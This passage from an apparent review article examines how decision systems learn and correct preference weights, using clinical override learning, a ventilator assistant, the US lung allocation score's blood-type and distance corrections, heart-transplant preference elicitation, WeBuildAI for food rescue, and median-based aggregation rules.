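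The estimate of capability is also partly circular, because the system rates a clinician as capable if its current values predict her decisions well. A doctor who disagrees with the system for good reasons will therefore look less capable, and her objections will count for less. A doctor who accepts nearly every recommendation will be easy to predict and could look highly capable, although her acceptances contain almost no information. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose rejecting any fitted model whose preferred treatments are associated with worse patient outcomes. This check brings back the selection problem, and they accept that it needs careful causal analysis of the outcome records.

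If the system wrongly stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so no new evidence arrives to correct the mistake. The mistake is also hard to detect, because override rates fall and the system appears to be working well. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing low-ranked recommendations in held-out cases and monitoring what the system has stopped recommending.

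Including the organisation's payment rules in R raises a different problem. A clinic that is paid per appointment may favour a referral, while one that earns more when patients recover may favour starting the drug at once. Conditioning on the payment rules helps the model predict both clinics' choices. But if the model is supposed to represent what a patient wants, how her clinic is paid should not affect the ranking.

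Singh and colleagues developed the proposal while working on a live clinical system. They report no test of it but say that validation is under way. Sorting overrides into categories may be the hardest step to validate, because clinicians do not label their overrides and the software has to infer the category from their past behaviour, their colleagues' choices and any reason they give. The same referral could reflect inexperience, a clinic rule or a sound judgement about the patient.

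### A ventilator assistant that learns from acceptances

*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that handles a rejection in two stages. The software combines several language model components with fixed safety checks to recommend settings for a patient on a mechanical ventilator. A clinician who rejects the recommendation states her reason and the settings she objects to. The software turns the objection into a constraint, returns to the step that caused the problem and produces a new plan. For example, if she objects only to the breathing rate, it can keep the ventilation mode and plan the settings again.

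The software updates its estimate of the clinician's preferences only after she accepts a plan. It uses a *contextual bandit*, a method for choosing repeatedly among options when the best one depends on the situation and only the chosen option gives feedback. The options are twelve kinds of preference, such as small cautious changes, bold changes towards a target, or priority for oxygen levels, lung protection or the patient's comfort. The update uses the patient's situation, the accepted settings, the record of rejected plans and a summary of what the exchange suggests about the clinician.

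Li and colleagues do not give the formula for this update, but a simple invented one illustrates it. Suppose the software rates a clinician's preference for small changes at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each accepted plan, it moves the rating a fifth of the way towards 1 if the changes were small, or a fifth of the way towards 0 if they were large. Three plans with small changes raise the rating to 0.74, and one plan with large changes then lowers it to 0.60. The software uses the new rating in its next recommendations.

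Li and colleagues replayed intensive care records containing 7,447 entries of ventilator settings and had the system predict the next setting that clinicians recorded. With GPT-5.2 as the language model, the mean squared error was 0.343 for the model alone, 0.128 for the system without preference information, and 0.102 for the full system. Preferences therefore accounted for about a tenth of the full system's improvement over the model alone. Experts who reviewed 100 rounds of adjustment rated the full system 4.11 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.89 for the system without preference information and 2.63 for the language model alone.

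The replay measures how closely the recommended settings matched what clinicians did, and no patient received those settings as part of the study. One clinician also worked through 100 rounds and tended to reject fewer plans in later rounds. The software may have learned the clinician's preferences, but the clinician may also have become used to the software or tired of rejecting its plans.

In the paper's worked case, the clinician rejected the first plan because it was not feasible locally, and the software replaced it with one she accepted. The software then used the accepted plan to update what it had learned about her preferences. If the summary of the exchange did not record that she had been forced into her second choice, the software could learn that she preferred it to the first. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

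### A drug that was out of stock

A simple fit can go wrong in this way very quickly. In the example of Emma's five drugs, sertraline ranks just ahead of venlafaxine when the weight w on sexual dysfunction is 0.1. The pharmacy has run out of sertraline, so her physician prescribes venlafaxine. Emma would have been happy with sertraline, but the system records only that she rejected it and chose venlafaxine.

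The system treats the override as an ordinary choice between the two drugs. Venlafaxine's lead over sertraline is 15w − 1.85, so raising w is the only way to explain the choice if the other weights are fixed. Suppose a prior pulls w towards 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the same thing happens with n patients who have Emma's probabilities. The system then finds the w that minimizes

n·log(1 + e^−(15w − 1.85)) + (w − 0.1)² / (2 × 0.05²)

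| Times sertraline was out of stock | Fitted weight w | Top drug once sertraline is back | Lead over the other drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | Sertraline | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.119 | Sertraline | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.134 | Venlafaxine | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.165 | Venlafaxine | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.195 | Venlafaxine | 1.08 |

After two such days, the system has learned to rank sertraline below venlafaxine for every patient like Emma. It has no attribute for availability, so it treats choices made because sertraline was out of stock as evidence of a dislike of sexual side effects. Escitalopram was never out of stock, but it also loses 0.6 points because it carries the same risk.

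The mistake can then grow even after sertraline is available again. The system recommends venlafaxine, and the physician accepts because it is a reasonable drug. If the system counts each acceptance as another choice of venlafaxine over sertraline, five acceptances raise w from 0.134 to 0.179. This is a small version of the problem that Singh and colleagues describe, in which a system stops making a recommendation and so stops collecting the evidence that could have restored it.

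Singh and colleagues' workflow category would probably cover this override, and the system would then discard it. That keeps the override from distorting the weight w, but it also loses the physician's choice of venlafaxine from the four drugs she could prescribe. If the system instead removes sertraline from the options before fitting, venlafaxine already has an 87 percent chance of being chosen under the old weight, so her choice moves w only from 0.100 to about 0.101. Had she picked bupropion, her choice would have been a good reason to raise w, and discarding the override would have wasted that information.

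The system could check the pharmacy's stock records to see which drugs were available, without input from the physician. But if she had rejected sertraline because of a reaction Emma once described to her, the system would have to prompt her for the reason.

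## A deployed case: changing the weights of the United States lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs organ allocation in the United States. When it changes the formula that ranks candidates for donated lungs, it affects everyone on the waiting list, whereas a physician who overrides a recommendation affects one patient. The OPTN has changed the formula twice since it took effect in March 2023. In September 2023 it gave more points to candidates with blood type O, and in May 2026 it gave more to candidates near the donor hospital. Researchers have measured what happened after the first change, and such measurements are rare in this literature. The case is direct evidence about correcting a formula in use, but only indirect evidence about correcting learned weights, because a committee chose most of the weights instead of fitting them to people's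 choices.

### How the committee built the score

The new score replaced the old distance zones with a sum of points out of 100. The table gives the maximum points for each attribute before and after the second correction, as listed in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Attribute | Who earns points | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Candidates with few expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
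| Survival after transplant | Candidates with long expected survival over five years | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Candidates with few compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Candidates with few compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Candidates with few compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Age | Candidates under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Living donation | Candidates who once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
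| Placement efficiency | Candidates near the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Each attribute has its own rating scale. Under the original score, candidates received 25 × (25ᵘ − 1)/24 points for urgency, where u is the share of the next year that the candidate would lose, on average, without a transplant. This curve rises steeply for candidates close to death, so someone who would lose half the year got only 4.2 of the 25 points. The scale for survival after transplant is linear.

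Some of the weights draw on people's comparisons. In the *analytic hierarchy process*, a respondent compares attributes two at a time and says how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose she says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after transplant, survival three times as much as distance, and urgency four times as much as distance. Her first two answers imply that the last figure should be six. To reconcile her answers, the method takes the geometric mean of each attribute's ratios, including a ratio of 1 to itself, and scales the results to add up to 1. For three attributes, this gives the same weights as the standard calculation. The weights here are 0.56 for urgency, 0.32 for survival and 0.12 for distance.

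These answers, like all weights, depend on the rating scales, because "four times as important as distance" could refer to a difference of 100 miles or 1,000.

OPTN used this process to collect the views of people involved in lung transplantation. It also drew on revealed preference analysis, which Stewart and colleagues used to infer weights from past rankings. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) attribute the 15 points for biology (blood type, antibodies and height) and the 20 points for patient access to the revealed preference work. The round numbers and the equal split of the 15 points suggest that the committee treated the inferred weights as a guide.

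The committee wanted to see the consequences of different weights for urgency, survival after transplant and placement efficiency before setting them. Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of the score on candidates who were waiting in 2018 and 2019. Three versions weighted urgency and survival equally, and the other three gave urgency twice the weight of survival.

| Rules | Weight on efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list over two years | Median distance (nautical miles) | Recipients who died within two years |
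|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old zones | – | 435 | 195 | 23.4% |
| Equal weights | 10% | 260 | 353 | 23.4% |
| Equal weights | 15% | 269 | 283 | 23.6% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 280 | 236 | 24.1% |
| Double weight on urgency | 10% | 231 | 345 | 23.7% |
| Double weight on urgency | 15% | 236 | 288 | 24.1% |
| Double weight on urgency | 20% | 247 | 245 | 23.9% |

The committee gave equal weight to urgency and survival after transplant, and 10 percent to efficiency. Doubling the weight on urgency would have prevented another 29 simulated deaths on the waiting list. By accepting those deaths, the committee expected to give more transplants to people who would live long afterwards, but the simulation shows little of this benefit because it followed recipients for only two years.

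So 60 of the 100 points depend on the committee's judgement of simulated results. Researchers inferred the survival estimates from patients' records, but these are predictions and contain no preferences. The share of donors compatible with each blood type comes from a 2019 count. The committee also chose the shapes of the curves, and the first correction repaired one of them.

### The first correction: blood type

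Type O candidates can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, but candidates of any blood type can receive type O lungs. The old rules generally offered lungs first to candidates with the donor's blood type. The new score dropped that priority and gave type O candidates extra points to compensate.

OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants Following Implementation* compares the three months before the change with the three months after it. Total lung transplants rose by 15.9 percent, and removals from the waiting list for death or severe illness fell from 52 to 30. But transplants for type O candidates fell from 308 to 276, or from 45.8 to 35.4 percent of all transplants, although these candidates made up about half of the waiting list. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that the share of type O lungs that went to type O recipients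 fell from 86.3 to 67.5 percent.

The simulation had predicted the opposite, a rise in the type O transplant rate from 1.54 per patient-year to at least 1.84. Staff investigated and found that the simulation let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type. This error had influenced the design, because the committee had considered giving blood type more weight and decided that doing so would give type O candidates too much priority.

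The points were also much smaller than the weight implied. Half of donors are incompatible with a type O candidate. The original curve converted that proportion to a rating of 0.091, which gave 0.455 points at a weight of 5. This was the most any blood type could receive, so over 90 percent of the nominal weight could never be awarded.

OPTN kept the weight at 5 and changed the scale. It divided each blood type's share of incompatible donors by type O's share, so type O's rating became 1, and applied a shallower curve to the other types.

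| Blood type | Incompatible donors | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The extra 4.5 points for blood type O equal the difference in urgency points between a candidate who would survive the whole year and one expected to survive about 175 days.

Giving blood type a larger weight would have been a clumsy substitute for changing the scale. Under the old scale, even the largest weight the committee considered, 20 percent, would have given type O candidates only 1.8 points. Blood type would have needed about 37 percent of the score to give them the same advantage over every other attribute as the new scale. Swanner reports that changing the scale generally improved type O access more than raising the weight did, without increasing deaths overall.

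The committee's leaders reviewed 11 rating scales and sent six to the full committee. Two of them tied the type O points to how urgent recent recipients had been. The committee rejected both because the urgency figures would shift and it would be "chasing" solutions, whereas the share of incompatible donors changes slowly.

It also checked the favoured scale with a corrected simulation and by re-sorting actual candidate lists from 2023, assuming that a candidate in the same position would accept the lungs. The re-sorting predicted that the median distance would rise from 359 to 409 nautical miles. HRSA reported a median of 417 in the first three months after the change, up from 379 in the preceding three months.

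### Who gained and who lost

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared adults waiting in the 201 days before the correction with those waiting in the 201 days after it. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival after transplant, height, antibodies and transplant centre. The transplant rate for type O candidates rose 29 percent (95 percent interval 13 to 47). It was still the lowest of any blood type, at 0.52 times the rate type A candidates had before the correction, up from 0.40 times.

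They also estimated what would have happened if OPTN had used the corrected scale from the start. They held the total number of transplants fixed, since a new ranking doesn't increase the supply of donor lungs.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths or removals for severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | 0 (fixed) | +0.1 |

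The correction did not reduce total deaths on the waiting list, but moved deaths from one group to others. The case for it rests on fairness, because type O candidates had been waiting longer and becoming sicker before they received lungs, for a biological reason they could not change. Someone who cares only about total deaths would see no reason for the correction, and outcome data can't resolve that disagreement.

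The estimates of deaths are less certain than the transplant rate, and Lyden and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Their model assumes that two candidates with the same urgency and expected survival after transplant face the same risk while waiting, whatever their blood type, so the estimated shift in deaths comes entirely from the shift in transplants. Comparing two periods also can't separate the effect of the new scale from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The increase in type O transplants still remained when the researchers used only the first four months of each period.

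The correction also changed access by height, although the points for height stayed the same. Before the correction, candidates 175 cm tall received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of candidates 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42, a change that a committee monitoring only blood type would have missed. Lyden and colleagues warn that changing one attribute in a composite score affects the influence of all the others, sometimes in unexpected directions.

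The committee had always wanted the score to help candidates who are hard to match, but a faulty prediction had hidden that the score was not doing so. This correction therefore did not require anyone to change their values. The second correction involved a disagreement about what to give up.

### The second correction: distance

By October 2025 the committee wanted to do more for type O candidates. In new simulations, summarised in the record of the 14 October meeting (OPTN, 2025), increasing the weight on blood type left total deaths and median distance about the same. But HRSA had reported a rise in *allocation out of sequence*, which happens when an organ goes to someone other than the next candidate on the ranked list. The Board of Directors decided to deal with this first, because improving the ranking does little good if organs aren't allocated in that order.

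An HRSA representative said that about 15 percent of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the practice was increasing and was associated with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients.

The Board's remedy assumes that the organisations that recover organs skip the list to save time. They must make offers in order, and each hospital has time to reply. OPTN (2025), in its summary of the committee's meeting on 30 October, reports that the median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 candidates rose from roughly 8 to 15 after March 2023. One member estimated that working down to the 20th candidate could take more than 11 hours. An organisation short of time may go straight to a hospital that usually accepts. If nearby candidates had more points, fewer hospitals would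 appear near the top of the list, and organisations would have less reason to skip it.

Some evidence supports this account. Out-of-sequence allocation was more common when more programmes appeared near the top of the list. HRSA also said that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new system had the largest effect. But most of the skipping happened very early in the list, before an organ recovery organisation would have contacted many hospitals. A committee member from one such organisation attributed many cases to timing problems involving the donor's family, the donor hospital or the recovery organisation. The committee also noted that a few of these organisations accounted for most cases.

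The Board raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent, reduced all the other weights in proportion and replaced the two existing distance scales with a single one. The published formulas give the following points:

| Distance (nautical miles) | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.83 | 14.70 |
| 200 | 8.71 | 12.98 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 8.25 |
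| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |
| 1,500 | 5.51 | 3.30 |

A candidate 200 miles away used to have 1.5 more points than one 1,000 miles away, and now has 9.2 more. Increasing the weight alone would have raised the gap to only 2.3 points, while changing the scale alone would have raised it to 6.2. Anyone who heard only that the weight on efficiency had risen from 10 to 15 percent would greatly underestimate the change. Between 200 and 400 miles, however, distance matters slightly less than before, because nearly all of the new penalty falls between 400 and 1,000 miles.

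Suppose one candidate is 200 miles from the donor and has 300 expected days of life in the next year without a transplant. Another is 1,000 miles away and matches the first in everything else except urgency. Under the old formula, the distant candidate came first if she had fewer than about 231 expected days, but now she must have fewer than about 92.

The second correction can also reverse the effect of the first. For example, type O lungs may become available when a type O candidate is 1,000 miles away and an otherwise equal type A candidate is 200 miles away. Before May 2026, the type O candidate led by 4.7 points for blood type and trailed by 1.5 for distance, so she ranked first. Now she leads by 4.4 points for blood type but trails by 9.2 for distance, so she ranks second.

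### What the experts recommended

The committee first simulated a higher weight with the old distance scales. The results suggested more deaths on the waiting list and worse access for type O candidates, and on 30 October the committee opposed any change likely to increase deaths. According to the summary in OPTN (2025), its 13 November plan still included a short-term trial of more efficiency points.

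On 17 November the committee considered three new distance scales. OPTN (2025), the record of that meeting, reports how the version that the Board later adopted performed in simulations. Median travel distance fell by about 100 nautical miles, access for type O candidates hardly changed, and deaths rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The median number of programmes among the first 25 candidates fell from 16 under the existing formula to 14. That number had earlier risen from about 8, so the new scale would reverse only a small part of the rise and, even if the Board's explanation is right, may be too weak to change behaviour much.

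Members also objected that out-of-sequence allocation had already been falling for two months without any change to the formula. All three scales slightly reduced transplant rates for children and appeared to reduce them for the shortest candidates, who already had the lowest rates. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the national data, warned that the change could make skipping worse if hospitals tried to compensate for patients who had lost access. HRSA replied that out-of-sequence allocation had affected about 90 percent of waiting patients and that the network now faced legal liability for it.

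*Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026), by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says that the Board went against the "unanimous opposition" of the committee's medical experts. The record of 17 November largely supports this. Twelve members voted for no change "pending monitoring period", and the record shows no votes for any other option. It lists 16 members as present but gives no reason why only 12 votes appear.

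But the claim leaves out the second vote, in which the Vice Chair asked members which option they would choose if they had to pick one. Nine chose the new scale with a weight of 15 percent, and three abstained. The Board adopted that option three days later, by 30 votes to 2. The experts all wanted to wait, and the Board recorded that the committee "unanimously expressed discomfort" with acting then (OPTN, 2025).

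Other claims on the patients' side overstate the record. A letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) says modelling shows the change will increase deaths on the waiting list, but the simulated increase was within the margin of error. One public comment says the Board took five points from the biological category, but the Board took 0.83 points from that category and the rest from urgency, survival after transplant and patient access.

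### After the change took effect

The new formula took effect on 7 May 2026 as an emergency measure and will expire after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently. Public comments closed on 3 July. Many of the early comments follow a template that the Lung Transplant Foundation wrote and 17 patient organisations endorsed, so their number is a poor measure of how many people reached the same view independently. The foundation and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation have since jointly opposed the change.

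On the public comment page for *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, OPTN says the change will shorten distances and improve compliance but will not completely end out-of-sequence allocation. The version of the page with comments from mid-June includes no final decision or results under the new formula. The monitoring plan calls for monthly figures and a detailed report every three months.

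Those reports will probably show any benefit well before they can show harm. At the rates Lyden and colleagues recorded, about 500 adults receive lungs in two months, so two months of data would probably reveal a fall from 15 to 10 percent in the share allocated out of sequence. But only about 29 adults die or become too sick for a transplant in that time. A 10 percent increase would be three more people, and the count typically varies by about five by chance. Even a comparison of two full years could easily miss an increase of that size.

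Out-of-sequence allocation began falling months before the formula changed, so a fall afterwards would not prove that the formula caused it. OPTN's plan partly deals with this by treating August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period of "increased awareness". Analysts can then check whether the decline sped up after May 2026, instead of comparing the new figures with those from 2024.

### Weights on outcomes instead of attributes

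The committee and the Board argued about whether distance should count for 10 or 15 percent, but they cared about deaths, travel and compliance. With the 2022 simulation, officials could be asked more directly whether they would accept nine more deaths on the waiting list over two years if the median lung travelled 70 fewer miles. Those were the simulated differences between giving efficiency 10 and 15 percent, with equal weights on urgency and survival. The figures are unreliable because of the blood type error and the old distance scales, but an official can understand what she is choosing when the question is put this way.

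Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people questions of this kind about heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They distinguish *attribute-level* weights, which set how much a patient's characteristics count, from *outcome-level* weights, which set how much the results of the whole system count. They argue that comparing two patients confuses means with ends, and that people should instead say what results they want and let a computer work out which allocation rule best achieves them.

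Each question showed two options, each with results for six outcomes. One option might offer 9.7 years of life gained per donor heart and 53.5 percent survival after a year on the waiting list. The other might offer 10.4 years and 67.4 percent, but fewer transplants for disadvantaged patients. Participants could choose either option or say it was too close to call. The software used each answer to rule out weights and pick the next question.

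The 26 participants came from academic communities and needed an average of about 40 questions each, with a range of 17 to 74. Their fitted weights predicted 75.8 percent of their answers to ten further questions, or 80.0 percent excluding answers that were too close to call. The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the overall transplant rate, 0.10 for the transplant rate of biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for that of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 for distance. Weights varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for survival on the waiting list.

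Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximize the averaged formula and tested it on simulated heart transplants from April to December 2019. They scored each policy relative to the best allocation possible with perfect knowledge of the future. The current policy scored 0.66 and the trained policy scored 0.95.

This comparison favours their policy because it was trained to maximize the same formula that scored the policies, whereas current policy was not designed to satisfy the 26 academics. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain scored 0.92 without using any elicited preferences, so the elicited weights account for little of the improvement over current policy. The weights did change who benefits. Under the trained policy, 66.2 percent of socio-economically disadvantaged patients received a transplant, compared with 60.8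 percent under the simple rule. Hearts travelled 731 miles on average, compared with 610 under current policy.

Outcome-level weights would have made the first lung correction easier to understand. The committee's goal of better access for type O candidates would have stayed on record, and the repair would have been to fix the simulation and recalculate the points. But the method also depends more on the simulation. With the blood type error, a computer would have searched for the best policy using a simulation that wrongly assumed type O candidates could accept any lungs.

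The lung score gives extra points to people who once donated an organ, in recognition of their donation rather than to improve overall outcomes. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* shows that fewer than ten of these donors joined the lung waiting list after March 2023, and that all of those who joined received transplants. A group that small would barely affect any system-wide average, so a policy trained only on such averages could drop the donors' priority and perform almost as well on them.

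## Participatory projects, interviews and conflicts between groups

Zilberstein and colleagues combined 26 people's views on heart transplants into one formula by averaging the weights, which hides who disagreed and about what. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead gave each participant a separate model and combined the models' outputs by vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Dispatchers had been choosing the recipients by hand, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

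### Two models of the same person

The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. Each began by answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The options differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and several other attributes. The researchers fitted weights to each person's answers with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which works like Bradley–Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic.

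Fifteen participants completed the later sessions, in which they also wrote explicit rules by assigning points to attribute values. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could refit their models. Participants next answered 50 new comparisons and saw both models as unlabelled graphs. They reviewed every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers, then picked the model that should represent them.

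Ten volunteers chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted 83 percent of the new answers on average and the rules predicted 78 percent. The fitted model was more accurate for ten people, the rules were more accurate for three, and the two tied for one. One volunteer's fitted model predicted only 56 percent of the answers, little better than guessing, while their rules predicted 80 percent.

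The comparison favours the fitted models because many people had retrained theirs after writing the rules, so those models reflected their latest thinking. One volunteer, for example, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. Writing rules led this volunteer to decide that size shouldn't matter, and they could apply that decision in the next batch of comparisons. Retraining of this kind corrects a learned model by changing the choices it learns from. Nobody edited the fitted weights directly, so this is the closest the project comes to testing corrections to a learned model.

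Four of the five people who kept their own rules thought their rules weighed the attributes better than the fitted models did. A fitted model might, for instance, give steadily more credit to larger organisations when the person it was fitted to did not want that. The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, kept his rules even though they predicted 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. Testing on held-out choices can't show that he was wrong, because those choices are also case-by-case answers.

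A staff member made the opposite choice. The comparisons reminded her of real deliveries and made her concentrate on travel time, whereas her rules favoured poorer areas. She liked the rules as an ideal but chose the fitted model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A designer who offers only one of these methods may therefore influence which priorities people express.

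### Letting the models vote

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations. The *Borda rule* then converts the ranks into points. With 100 organisations, the one a model ranks first gets 99 points, the second gets 98 and the last gets none. The organisation with the highest total across all models comes first.

All but one participant thought a person's influence should depend on their role. On average they gave 46 percent of the votes to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the six donors had fewer than two. The donors agreed that their own group should have the least say.

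Lee and colleagues tested the combined system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations to 100 if one receives them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers' decisions | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
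| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have lowered the Gini index further, to 32, so the more even distribution is not evidence that the participants chose good weights. The dispatchers distributed donations unevenly partly out of habit, such as thinking first of organisations they had used recently, and almost any rule that considers the whole list would reduce this unevenness. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice did not produce it. But a single designer who cared about poverty might have achieved the same shift, and the study did not test this.

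These results are simulated. In use, a dispatcher would choose from the top twelve recommendations, and organisations could turn food down. Lee and colleagues planned a field deployment as their next step. *Current Projects*, a web page from a University of Texas at Austin laboratory, describes the framework as work with an international food rescue organisation, but this does not show how real deliveries changed.

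Participants generally thought the process made the algorithm fairer. Showing people one another's models also corrected some assumptions. Staff had expected volunteers to care most about driving time, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

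The kidney interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* show what such models may miss. The researchers asked 20 American adults to imagine advising a hospital committee, then discussed three pairs of patients with each. When participants rated five descriptions of how they decide, many chose weighting the attributes and adding up the weights as the closest match, but they could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much.

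Their reasoning about particular patients was less like a weighted sum. Half used thresholds or other nonlinear scales. Some cared only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because losing a parent would be terrible for one child or two. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A better rating scale could represent both views. Two people said dependents matter only if the dependents or the patient are young, which would require an attribute that combines dependents and age.

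A weight also doesn't show the reason behind it. Some participants wanted to consider past drinking or smoking because it might predict how well a patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. If new data showed that past drinking did not predict outcomes, only the second reason would remain.

Ignoring small differences is harder to repair. One participant put years of life gained first and looked at dependents only when the years were close. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and consider three invented patients:

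| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 14 | 2 |
| C | 18 | 1 |

The participant chooses A over B based on dependents because their years are close, and chooses B over C for the same reason. But the participant chooses C over A, because a difference of eight years is too large to ignore. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce this cycle. The participant might accept the cycle as a fair result of a sensible rule, or might want to change the rule after seeing it. If they want to change the rule, a model that fails to reproduce their choices could be closer to what they want.

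The food project suggests that a simple model may still predict well. Lee and colleagues compared a weighted sum with neural networks, decision trees and another complex method, and the weighted sum was the most accurate and the easiest to explain. With 50 or 100 answers per person, a flexible model can easily fit noise. The interviews included only three comparisons per person, too few to measure how often a weighted sum would be wrong, so they don't contradict this finding.

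But a model that predicts well can still mislead someone who tries to correct it. Suppose a person cares only whether a patient has any dependents, and the fitted model gives 0.5 points for each dependent. She sees that three dependents earn 1.5 points, thinks this is too much and halves the weight. The model now undervalues the difference between none and one, which is the only difference she cares about. She needed to change the scale so that it scored whether the patient has any dependents instead of how many, but she could not tell this from the model's accuracy.

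### When corrections conflict

Even if everyone has an accurate model, someone has to combine the models. Suppose five committee members want an attribute to have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean is 0.34. If the last member reports 1.0 instead of 0.5, the mean rises to 0.44, much closer to what she wants. The median is 0.3 in both cases.

The others can exaggerate too. If all five exaggerate as much as it helps them, the three who want the lowest weights report 0, the other two report 1.0, and the mean is 0.40. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, but the reports no longer show what anyone wanted.

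The median removes this incentive when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each person has one favourite value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Someone whose favourite is above the median can report an even higher number without changing the median. If she reports a number below the median, she can only move the result away from her favourite. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) restates a result that Moulin published in 1980 about rules for choosing a single number. If such a rule gives no one a reason to misreport, treats everyone alike and never jumps in response to a small change, it takes a median of the reports together with some fixed values, called *phantoms*, that the designer adds in advance.

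Preferences over weights are not always single-peaked. An official might most want distance to count for 15 percent of an organ's allocation score, which she thinks is enough to change how hospitals behave. Her second choice might be 0 percent and her last choice 10 percent, which she thinks would cause deaths without changing hospitals' behaviour. If her four colleagues report 0, 0, 10 and 15, an honest report of 15 produces a median of 10, her last choice. If she reports 0 instead, the median is 0, her second choice.

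The median has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. When people estimate the same quantity with normally distributed errors, the median of a large group has about 57 percent more variance than the mean. The median can also ignore a large minority. Freeman and colleagues give the example of 100 voters who want the whole budget spent on one project and 99 who want it spent on another. The median gives everything to the first project, while the mean splits the money almost equally.

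Evenly spaced phantoms offer a compromise for two weights that add up to one. With five members, the phantoms are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Rule | Everyone honest | Last member reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Median with evenly spaced phantoms | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Using phantoms gives the same result as the mean that all five would reach by exaggerating, but lets them report honestly. In the budget example, this would divide the money in proportion to the voters.

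### Weights that must add up to one

The median becomes harder to use with three or more weights that must sum to one. Suppose three people want (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The median for each attribute is 0.3, so the total is only 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 gives every attribute a weight of one third, but with this rescaling people can again gain by lying. If the first person reports (0.64, 0.26, 0.10), the rescaled weights are about (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). These differ from the weights she wants by a total of 0.50, compared with 0.53 if she is honest.

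Freeman and colleagues avoid the rescaling by moving the phantoms upwards together until the medians sum to one. In this example, evenly spaced phantoms again give a third to each attribute, and the first person's lie no longer changes the result. They prove that nobody can gain by lying under any such rule if people judge a result by the sum of the gaps between its weights and their own. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that this protection fails for single-peaked preferences in general. It also mentions an experiment in which people were often honest under a rescaled median, so a rule open to manipulation may still work tolerably well.

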